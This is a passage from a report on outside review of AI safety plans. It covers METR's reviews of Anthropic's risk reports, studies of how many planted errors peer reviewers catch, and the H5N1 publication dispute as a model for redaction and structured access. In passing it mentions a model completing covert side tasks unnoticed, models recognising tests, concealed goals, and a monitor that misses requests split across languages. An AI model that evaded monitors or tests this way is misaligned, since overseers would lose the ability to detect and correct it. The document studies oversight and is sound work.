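Anthropic settled some of METR's other objections by answering them privately. METR had wanted to know more about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic sent further results and disclosed that its automatic scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor, and it dropped some other issues entirely after similar exchanges. Because Anthropic did not put these answers in its report, the public has to rely on METR's judgement that they were good enough.

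Anthropic's report had described Opus 4.6 as much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task during normal work without attracting attention. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments behind this claim had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. The mistake had made the model look more dangerous than it was, so Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the report's other experiments, adjustments that someone who had only the report would not have made.

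Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the February text. That review is more useful for estimating the value of outside review because it shows what Anthropic would have published without outside feedback.

METR looked at the employee survey again when it reviewed a different Anthropic risk report, on the danger that AI might automate scientific research. For that review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR had the survey's exact wording. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%. A survey heading also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have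 nudged people towards a low answer.

Anthropic then disclosed that one of the five employees it had followed up with had never directly answered the question. It had counted that person as a "no". Before METR found the error, its own March review had repeated the claim that all five changed their answers. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and one smaller overstatement, and removed one significant and one minor issue.

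METR still had a larger objection to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR said that AI systems could speed up progress enormously without full automation, for instance if they did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

In its May summary, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of the model automating an important field of research. A reviewer of an unreleased model would have no record of public use to consider.

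### What readers of public text can find

Outside readers can compare companies' documents, even though most can't send a company two dozen questions. Stelling and colleagues did this when they scored twelve companies' frameworks. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of what each framework lacked was therefore already in another company's. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not listed in advance, and seven of the twelve got no credit for involving internal auditors.

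Stelling and colleagues also noticed that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds from its framework between the draft and the final version. xAI's model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. This finding required no confidential material, but it depended on xAI having published the draft.

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. They used public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The highest overall grade was a C+, and three companies failed. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. It also noted OpenAI's disclosure that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use.

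The two rankings don't fully match. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's experts put Google DeepMind well ahead. This is probably because Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, whereas the experts also considered research, test results and conduct.

Both groups acknowledge the limits of working from public text. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could get credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch anything. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, and could not assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

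| Fault in a safety plan | Can a reader of the public text find it? | Can a reviewer with private access find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A promise is vague or missing | Yes | Yes |
| A new version drops an earlier promise | Yes, if both versions are public | Yes |
| The conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence | Yes, unless a redaction hides a step | Yes |
| The developer has misreported a result | Only if another public document contradicts it | Often, by asking for the original data |
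| An experiment was faulty | Rarely | If the developer shares the data or admits the fault |
| The developer is mistaken about its own model | Rarely | Sometimes, if a question makes staff check |
| The developer is lying | Rarely | Sometimes, through staff interviews or independent tests |

Private access helps reviewers most with the faults in the lower half of the table. Faults in the upper half still go unnoticed if nobody looks for them, and a public plan can have many more readers than a private one.

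### How many errors reviewers miss

The number of errors that reviewers find is a poor guide to how many they miss, so researchers at medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, described an experiment in which Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Of the 221 who responded, half found two errors or fewer, including 16% who found none, and nobody found more than five.

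A later trial by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, had a similar result. The researchers sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Some reviewers do much worse than average. According to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, nearly a quarter of reviewers in a trial with nine planted errors found at most one.

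Training reviewers helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* surveys ten trials. In the one that measured error detection, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, has little confidence in most of these studies.

Reviewers do badly with real errors as well as planted ones, which might be unusually easy or hard to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts how 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious manuscript failed to realise that its results did not support its conclusions. This is the most worrying result for safety plans,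 because they exist to justify a conclusion.

These figures don't apply directly to AI. Journal reviewers usually work alone from a finished text, while METR spent weeks on each report and could question its writers, so it probably finds a larger share of the errors. But AI evaluators still lack settled methods, whereas medical researchers have had decades to agree on what a sound clinical trial looks like. Nobody seems to have planted errors in a safety plan to see how many an evaluator finds. A developer could do this cheaply, with the evaluator's consent, to learn how far to trust a favourable review.

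Suppose that one plan in five has a serious flaw, and that reviewers never report a flaw that isn't there. If a reviewer who catches 30% of serious flaws finds nothing, the chance that the plan has one falls only from 20% to about 15%. If the reviewer catches 80%, it falls to about 5%. So letting a reviewer see more can be worthwhile even when the review finds nothing, provided the extra material makes them much more likely to notice a flaw.

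Adding reviewers is another way to catch more errors. Four people who each independently find 30% of errors would together find 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. But people with different training are less likely to overlook the same things, which is a reason to show a passage on biological weapons to a biologist as well as an AI specialist. METR said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate whether AI research gives early warning of automation in those fields.

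AI reviewers already do better than the BMJ's human reviewers at finding planted errors, though they were tested on different papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the strongest system found 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers, while two specialised open-weight reviewers found almost none. A developer could run an AI reviewer on its own computers and have the whole plan checked without showing the sensitive parts to anyone new.

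In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted information from a paper. Withholding part of a safety plan creates the same kind of gap, and a reader who doesn't know that something is missing may never ask about it. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so his results don't show how long people would take to dismiss complaints about passages that were fine.

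### If the reviewer agrees, was the review worth it?

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews and classed no issue as critical. A developer worried about leaks could reasonably ask why it should show outsiders its most sensitive material if they only confirm its conclusion.

Three reviews are too few to settle this. Even if one risk report in four had a critical flaw and METR never missed one, METR would still have a 42% chance (0.75 cubed) of finding none in three reports. All three reports also came from one company that had volunteered for the scrutiny, which a developer with more to hide would be less likely to do.

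Reviewers can also agree with a report's conclusion when its argument fails. METR said that, without outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information about the report on automated research and would have classed some issues as critical if the answers had not been good enough. Its finding of no critical issues therefore rests partly on how Opus 4.6 had behaved in public. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer of its errors than those who did. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

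Defenders of review can reply that Anthropic changed all three reports, or was expected to, before the final versions came out. Some of the changes were small. Adding the word "modest" to a description of the survey made one sentence more accurate but did not improve safety. The correction about training pressure was more important because it weakened a reason for trusting the model. METR had also urged Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and by October 2025 the company had suggested steps toward doing so for future models.

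The public was already using the models when METR finished its reviews, so the reviews could not have delayed a release. In October 2025 METR warned that models might recognise Anthropic's tests, and recommended better ways to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Both issues came up again as major objections in March 2026. A developer estimating what it would lose by keeping a plan private should therefore count a reviewer's findings at full value only if the review comes before the decision and someone has to act on the result.

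Reviews should also become more valuable as models improve. In 2025 METR could tolerate gaps in the argument about concealed goals because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks. The same gaps might well be critical in a report on a model that could work alone for weeks.

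## How biosecurity reviewers decided what to publish

METR's reviewers judged whether Anthropic's arguments were sound. Biologists have more experience than AI developers with the separate question of how much of a sensitive document to publish. Since 2005, a US government board has advised on several unpublished papers that might help someone make a biological weapon. In the best-known case, it advised two research teams to leave out their methods, then reversed itself four months later, partly because nobody had found a workable way to share the omitted details with the people who needed them.

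### A board that could only advise

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Congress then asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to oversee legitimate research that terrorists could exploit. Their 2004 report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more virulent. It also proposed a national advisory board. The 23 members of the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) took their oath in June 2005, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first appeared in Nature in May 2012.

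The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that funds much of the country's medical research, managed the board. The board's members had no legal authority to stop a journal from publishing a paper or to make an author change one (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

Within months the board had its first case, two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed millions. Some scientists thought it irresponsible to bring back an extinct virus at all, but the researchers had already done so, and the board could only advise on the text. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing* reports that the board unanimously supported full publication, judging that the benefits outweighed the risks. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chair in 2012, later wished the members had taken more time,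 because a more careful decision could have shaped policy before the next hard case.

In 2007 the board proposed that researchers and their institutions look for dual-use research of concern (DURC) at the start of a project, and that the government prepare ways to publish sensitive results in restricted form. Scientists resisted the extra procedures, and little came of either proposal.

### Two papers about bird flu

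By spring 2012 the World Health Organization had received reports of 602 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and about 60% of the patients had died. Nearly all of them had caught the virus from birds. Health officials feared that it might evolve to spread from person to person, and in 2006 a National Institutes of Health (NIH) panel called for experiments on how that could happen. NIH later funded Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Both produced viruses that could travel through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a stand-in for people.

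The experiments matched at least two of the seven kinds on the 2004 list. Yet a member of the NIH panel recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface" when the panel chose its priorities. They arose after Fouchier and Kawaoka submitted their papers to Science and Nature. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the board, explains in *H5N1* that the manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who alerted the health department, which consulted the board.

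On 12 October 2011, eight members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks, they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. They then unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government announced this advice on 20 December. It was the first time the board had recommended any restriction.

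Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had disliked redaction and feared a slippery slope, but the evidence persuaded him that the experiments were too easy to repeat. The members wrote in their published explanation, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that they wanted the world to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which nobody had been sure of before the experiments. Health officials could act on that fact without knowing how the two teams had produced the viruses.

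The journals' editors agreed to consider shortened papers, but only if researchers and health officials who needed the full details could get them. In January 2012 about forty influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, began a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. The pause eventually lasted a year.

In mid-February the WHO held a closed meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by academic influenza researchers. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which had not been clear to every reader of the original manuscripts. The meeting favoured full publication once the organisers had dealt with questions of security and public communication. Imperiale (2012), a virologist on the US board, noted that a group of mostly scientists had reached a different conclusion from a board with a broader membership. The choice of reviewers may have mattered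 as much as the evidence, although the scientists in Geneva also had information the board had lacked in November.

NIH asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. On 29 and 30 March 2012 its members read the manuscripts for two hours, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

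### Why twelve members said yes and six said no

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that officials who knew the mutations could watch for them in wild viruses and choose better vaccine strains. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks might also stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information.

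The six dissenters objected only to Fouchier's paper. They believed his viruses were as dangerous as the original H5N1 strain and that the paper would directly help someone who wanted to make one. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract people from the mutations that mattered. Even with a perfect list, the existing surveillance system was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread.

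The two sides disagreed about how much Fouchier's paper would help attackers and whether defenders could use it. Kawaoka's paper caused no such split because he had used a less virulent hybrid virus. Even the majority did not want Fouchier to add anything that would enable someone to build a virus that was both lethal and airborne.

Several members were unhappy with the process. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted no, said he had too little time to assess new data that nobody had peer-reviewed. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher, complained in a letter that the presentations were one-sided and designed to favour publication. The NIH official who directed the board disagreed. Keim said even the twelve who voted yes were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was.

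The board's position within NIH also raised doubts, because NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the board and funded the research of many of its members. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had voted according to his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute behind the grants, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Ehrlich later proposed an independent presidential commission with its own staff and budget, where an agency would have only a limited role in discussing research it had funded.

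On 20 April 2012 NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice, The Scientist reported. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Fouchier's had appeared in Science by July. No publicly known attack has drawn on either paper. This is only weak evidence that the twelve were right, because biological attacks are so rare that a bad decision might do no visible harm for decades.

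### Why sharing the details with approved scientists failed

The board's first recommendation had depended on structured access, in which approved scientists and health officials would receive details withheld from the public. When the board met in March, the government had still not found a way to provide that access.

Collins said no such system could be ready soon, because of export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws. Governments usually exempt openly published research from export controls, but details withheld from a paper may need an export licence. A foreign health ministry that received the details might have to release them to anyone who requested them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, also saw redaction as a way of withholding information from them, which put a recent international agreement on sharing influenza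 viruses at risk.

No agency was willing to run the system either, Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths*. Whoever ran it would have had to decide which of the world's influenza researchers qualified, verify their identities and respond if one of them leaked the details.

US policy offered no option between unrestricted publication and classification. A 1985 presidential directive says that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify it where national security requires control. Classification would have shut out most of the foreign scientists and officials the board wanted to reach.

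Tu doubts that a list of approved readers would have provided much security. Hundreds of scientists would have qualified, and a skilled attacker might be one of them. The FBI identified Bruce Ivins, a US government anthrax researcher, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, and he could easily have shown a legitimate need to read about the subject. Other scientists also already knew a good deal about the H5N1 work, which Fouchier had described at a conference in Malta in September 2011. One critic, who wanted the research itself to stop, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile".

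These objections show that a restricted list can leak or admit the wrong person. But it would still have kept the methods from people who had some training and no position in the field, and they probably had the most to gain from them.

With selective sharing ruled out, the board could recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. The majority's written reasons for the March vote concern the science, and some members had learned that the viruses were less lethal than they had thought. But Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. The vote therefore doesn't show how many of the twelve members who chose full publication over none thought that the November advice had been wrong.

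Despite the board's approval, the Dutch government told Fouchier in early April 2012 that publishing without an export licence would break the law. Dutch export rules cover knowledge, so he could break them without sending any virus abroad. The rules normally exempt fundamental research, but the authorities decided that his did not qualify. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without a licence, and he also needed one to discuss the work with foreigners. Fouchier first said he would ignore the demand, then applied for a licence and received one.

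An AI developer with staff or reviewers in several countries could run into similar trouble. Its lawyers should find out which parts of a plan need a licence before it promises to share those parts with a foreign institute. In other respects the developer's task is much easier than the board's was. The developer may need to reach only a dozen reviewers, whom it can name in advance and bind by contract, whereas the H5N1 details were useful to health officials across the world.

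### When restriction might be justified

After the H5N1 case the board tried to describe in advance the kind of paper that might need special handling. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) names four features that could justify cutting a text, delaying it or limiting its readers:

- The research creates a virus that could do substantial harm to human or animal populations.
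- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing, weak or hard to obtain.
- Someone could misuse the work with little further information, using skills and materials that are easy to get.

A paper does not need all four to warrant restriction. A large enough danger might justify it even if the harm were distant or the work hard to repeat. The board conceded that its members would have to rely on "informed but subjective judgments", as their 12-to-6 split had shown.

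The list suits a safety plan quite well. Suppose a passage describes a wording that gets past a model's filter for questions about biological weapons. Anyone with an account could try it the same day, so harm could come soon and misuse would take no special skill. The amount of harm would depend on what a user could then learn from the model. The main difference is in how quickly countermeasures can be made, since a developer can often repair its own filter much faster than the world can produce a new vaccine.

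### Rules that moved the decision earlier

Most people involved in the H5N1 case thought the review had come too late. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and both teams had written up their methods. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government issued a policy for identifying dual use research of concern (DURC) before funding it. Several more rules followed, all centred on federally funded research.

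| Rule | What leads to a special review | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| DURC policy, 2012 | Work with any of 15 dangerous agents that experts would expect to have any of seven effects, such as easier transmission | The agency paying for the work |
| Health department framework, 2017 | Making, moving or using a pathogen that someone has enhanced until it could cause a pandemic | A departmental panel above the funding agency |
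| Combined policy, 2024 | A broader range of DURC, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and funding agency, with a department-level panel for possible pandemic pathogens |
| High-risk research policy, 2026 | Work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways | The institution, then a single federal review body |

The 2012 policy would have caught both H5N1 projects when the scientists first applied for money, but it relied on a fixed list. Imperiale objected that such a list misses dangerous work on other microbes and treats a weakened strain like a deadly one. The 2017 framework was based instead on what the finished pathogen could do.

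According to Epstein, the health department reviewed only four projects in seven years under that framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of the third, and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work never reached the reviewers, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

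Reviewers of AI safety plans could face the same problem. If a developer's staff decide which passages an outside reviewer needs to see, the reviewer's verdict covers only those passages. A reviewer should therefore be able to pick some of the remaining passages at random and read those too.

The rules also became more cautious about openness. A 2013 framework for H5N1 grants required that researchers expect to share their results broadly. White House guidance in 2017 instead asked for results to be "responsibly communicated", and the 2024 policy kept that wording. The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month an executive order called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. NIH issued its first instructions on the order on 7 May (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

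The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in ways that could have serious consequences for society. Projects that might fall under this definition need a recommendation from an independent federal review body. The government had 90 days to set up that body, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review committees. The suspension continues until the new system is in place. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026), some infectious-disease experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

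The policy is much milder on publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on borderline work, and it requires authors to describe the precautions they took if a journal asks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's emergency-preparedness office, adds that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. In 2012, all 18 voting members called for a system for sharing withheld details with approved readers, but the policy does not set one up.

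Its rules for self-assessment are more useful to AI developers. Each lead scientist must state in writing whether a project could count as dangerous, and an official at the institution must certify that the application is truthful. The federal body may then audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Scientists who deliberately give a false answer, and their institutions, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. An AI developer could handle its redactions the same way, with a named employee signing the reason for each one and an outsider checking a sample.

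### A tiered release in 2025

In October 2025 Science published a paper that used the kind of controlled access the board had wanted for H5N1. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences linked to known toxins and pathogens. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with colleagues from several other organisations, used AI tools to design altered versions of dangerous proteins, only on a computer, and found that the software missed many of them.

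The authors told the makers of the screening software about the weakness before publishing and helped them improve it. Detection rose greatly, though the software still missed a small share of the altered proteins most likely to work. The paper describes the weakness and the fix. Researchers who want the sensitive data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works on preventing misuse of biology. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused. It checks who applicants are, where they work and what they plan to do, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The authors also arranged funding for the scheme, and for ways to lift the restrictions if the danger fades.

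Before publication, the authors solved most of the problems that had defeated the H5N1 plan. They had a host willing to do the work, money to pay for it and a journal that accepted the arrangement. Their case was also easier because the material was digital, the people who most needed it were a fairly small group of screening specialists, and nobody's pandemic preparations depended on it.

It is too early to say how well the scheme keeps out the wrong people. IBBIS can check an applicant's employer much more easily than their intentions, so Tu's point about Ivins still applies. How much the withheld data would help an attacker also depends on how widely companies screen, because an attacker who can order from a company that doesn't screen has no need for a way around the software. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the latest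 US screening rules cover federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend them to everyone else.

### What changes when a developer judges its own plan

The biosecurity board reviewed finished research by other people, whereas a developer deciding what to cut from its safety plan is judging its own work. Its incentives usually differ too. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, since scientists build careers on their papers, so Imperiale argued that researchers should have to show convincingly that the risks of publishing were insignificant. A company may gain more from keeping its plan private, and under Imperiale's rule it could do that without making any case for secrecy. For safety plans, whoever wants to withhold a passage should have to justify withholding it. That is closer to the board's starting point, which favoured unrestricted communication unless someone could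 directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near future, or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify.

Redaction also does more harm to a safety plan than to a virology paper. The most important news in the H5N1 papers was that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, and a health minister could act on that without seeing the methods. If a developer publishes its conclusion that the risk is very low but withholds the evidence, readers learn only what the company believes. The board's 2011 compromise, to release the conclusions and withhold the details, would remove most of what an outside reviewer of a safety plan needs.

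The board's members misjudged how lethal the viruses were until the authors explained their results in person. Similarly, METR learned important facts about Anthropic's models only by asking. Whoever decides on redactions should talk to the people who wrote the passages and to someone with no stake in whether the passages are released.

Imperiale estimated that the board's members, who had other jobs, spent thousands of hours on the two papers. A frontier developer may produce several long risk reports a year, so it can't give every paragraph that much attention. It could settle routine cases by written rules and save the long arguments for the few passages where wrongly publishing or wrongly withholding them would do serious harm.

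In March 2012 the board published its vote count and the minority's reasons, so outsiders could see that a third of the voting members thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to release. A developer could do the same when its own staff disagree about a redaction, without revealing the passage. The board's earlier deliberations had been confidential, and Ehrlich recalls that leaks, wrong guesses and reporting errors damaged its credibility while its members could not respond. A company that explains its redactions only after someone complains can expect similar problems, and it will have less claim to the benefit of the doubt than the board did, because it has a product to sell.

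## Choosing how much each reviewer may see

In March 2012 the biosecurity board could recommend only full publication or none, because there was no system for sharing the bird flu methods with selected readers. An AI developer has more options. It can publish one passage on its website, let two biologists read another in a supervised room, and keep the names of its decoy files internal.

### From models to documents

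Toby Shevlane developed the idea of structured access to AI models in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets people send it questions, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 since 2020. Users can use the model without getting a copy of its weights, so they can't remove its safeguards. The developer can also refuse certain requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

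Most of these controls don't work for documents. People can use a model without having a copy of it, but they have to read a document to use it, and they will remember what they read. The developer can't see what they do with that knowledge or withdraw it a month later. Partial access also works less well, because a safety case with one step missing may be useless, whereas a model that refuses questions about viruses is still useful for most other purposes. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on choosing the right reader and limiting what that person can take away.

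### Eight access levels

| Access level | What the reader can conclude | How the contents could leak | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Whether the argument holds as written | Nothing is left to leak | Attackers and rivals read it too | The passage would help attackers little, or outsiders could improve it |
| Public version with redactions | Whether the visible steps hold | Readers work out the gaps from other documents | Suspicion about what is missing | A few passages are dangerous and the argument survives without them |
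| Summary | What the summary's author believes | The conclusion may itself be sensitive | Nobody can check the reasoning | Readers need the result but would not check the evidence |
| Full text under a confidentiality agreement | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence given | A stolen laptop or a careless email | Contracts, and security at the reviewer's end | The passage holds trade secrets, or weaknesses with a fix on the way |
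| On-site reading without copies | The same, with less time and help | Memory and notes | Travel and slower work | One stolen copy would do lasting harm |
| Embedded evaluator | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete | The same ways as through an employee | Staff time, and the risk that the evaluator becomes too friendly | The verdict depends on facts outside the plan |
| Government reviewer with clearance | Whether the plan agrees with classified facts | Espionage, or officials talking to the press | Delay, and dependence on one government | Judging the passage takes state secrets |
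| No outside reader | Nothing beyond the company's word | Theft, or a disloyal employee | Mistakes survive | No reviewer needs the detail, such as a password |

The number of readers falls from the top level to the bottom, but the amount each reader learns does not fall. An embedded evaluator may discover things that no version of the plan contains. Most plans will need several levels at once, since a single plan can contain both a harmless threshold and instructions that someone could use to do harm.

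### What a public reader misses

A public version can mislead readers even when every sentence in it is true. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

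Someone who read only the public text could reasonably have inferred a factor of 1.3. After reading the private version and other internal data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Before deciding that a public version is enough, a developer could ask someone who has read only that version to state its main findings, then compare the answer with what the developer's own staff believe.

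Summaries have the same weakness to a greater degree, so it matters who writes them. An insurer that reads a developer's own summary learns what the developer thinks, but if an outside reviewer reads the full plan and writes the summary, the insurer at least gets a second opinion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose dividing access this way for audits. The company's board and executives would get the auditor's full report, as would regulators in some cases, and everyone else would get a redacted or summarised version.

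### Confidential copies, and how METR protects them

Under a confidentiality agreement, a reviewer can work at their own desk, check the figures with their own software and discuss a doubtful step with colleagues. The developer then depends on the reviewer's security as well as its own. METR (2026) described its precautions in February.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and staff put the level at the start of each document and chat channel name so that nobody has to remember it. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which developer made it and what it can do, and nobody else at METR can see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which model it is. For each evaluation, the team also makes a secret copy of METR's testing software that only team members can open.

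Many of the precautions are against ordinary carelessness. METR warns its staff about meeting titles displayed outside conference rooms, thin walls, and bets on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. Truthful denials can also reveal information. If an evaluator readily denies having access to one company's new model but declines to answer about another's, the listener may infer that the evaluator has access to the second. New employees practise with a colleague who asks them awkward questions, and staff keep a log of slips and near misses.

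METR also restricts its systems to approved devices, encrypts some material so that only authorised computers can open it, and takes security advice from outside experts. Thieves still stole METR's access key the following month. IT Pro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how a researcher had left the server holding the key reachable from the internet behind a Google login. The thieves used up $600,000 of credits that a developer had given METR, and nobody noticed for weeks. The same mistake could have been far more serious on a server that held a developer's risk report.

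A professor with good judgement but only an ordinary university laptop can't match even this level of protection. The developer can ask them to read the document where it is kept, rather than turn them away.

### Reading rooms for chemical plants

Since the 1990s, the Clean Air Act has required American plants that hold large amounts of a dangerous chemical to file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan includes a worst-case analysis, which estimates how far a toxic cloud would spread if the largest tank failed and how many people live within that distance. These figures are useful to neighbours and fire brigades, but they could also help a terrorist choose a target.

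The EPA had intended to put the plans of about 15,000 plants online in 1999, but the FBI objected to a searchable national list of worst cases. That August, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The law exempted the plans' accident analyses from freedom-of-information requests for a time and required the government to design a safer form of access. Under rules issued in 2000, the government opened at least 50 reading rooms. Each month, anyone with photo identification could read the analyses for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as those for plants near their home or work. Visitors could take notes but not make copies.

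Other people got the same information in other forms. Local emergency officials could get full analyses for their work. Most plants had to summarise theirs at a public meeting. The EPA also ran a service that told people whether an address might be within reach of an accident, without showing them the analysis.

The monthly limit mainly protected the national list. One person reading ten analyses a month would need 125 years to get through all 15,000, but a terrorist who had already picked a plant could read about it on the first visit. An AI developer has only a few plans, so a quota would achieve little. The ban on copies and the visitor record would be more useful. On-site reading protects long technical material much better than it protects a simple trick, because a reader can remember that a monitor misses requests split across languages but would struggle to remember 400 test questions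 or a long laboratory protocol.

Chemical plants also had a natural set of readers, the people who lived nearby. A frontier model could harm people anywhere, so the developer has to choose readers by what they know. It should also give them decent working conditions, because a biologist who may not take the text away can't test its figures at home or ask a colleague about a puzzling paragraph. The developer can lend a computer with the right software and let two experts visit together. METR used company-supplied laptops to review thousands of log entries about the attack on Hugging Face, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

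### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

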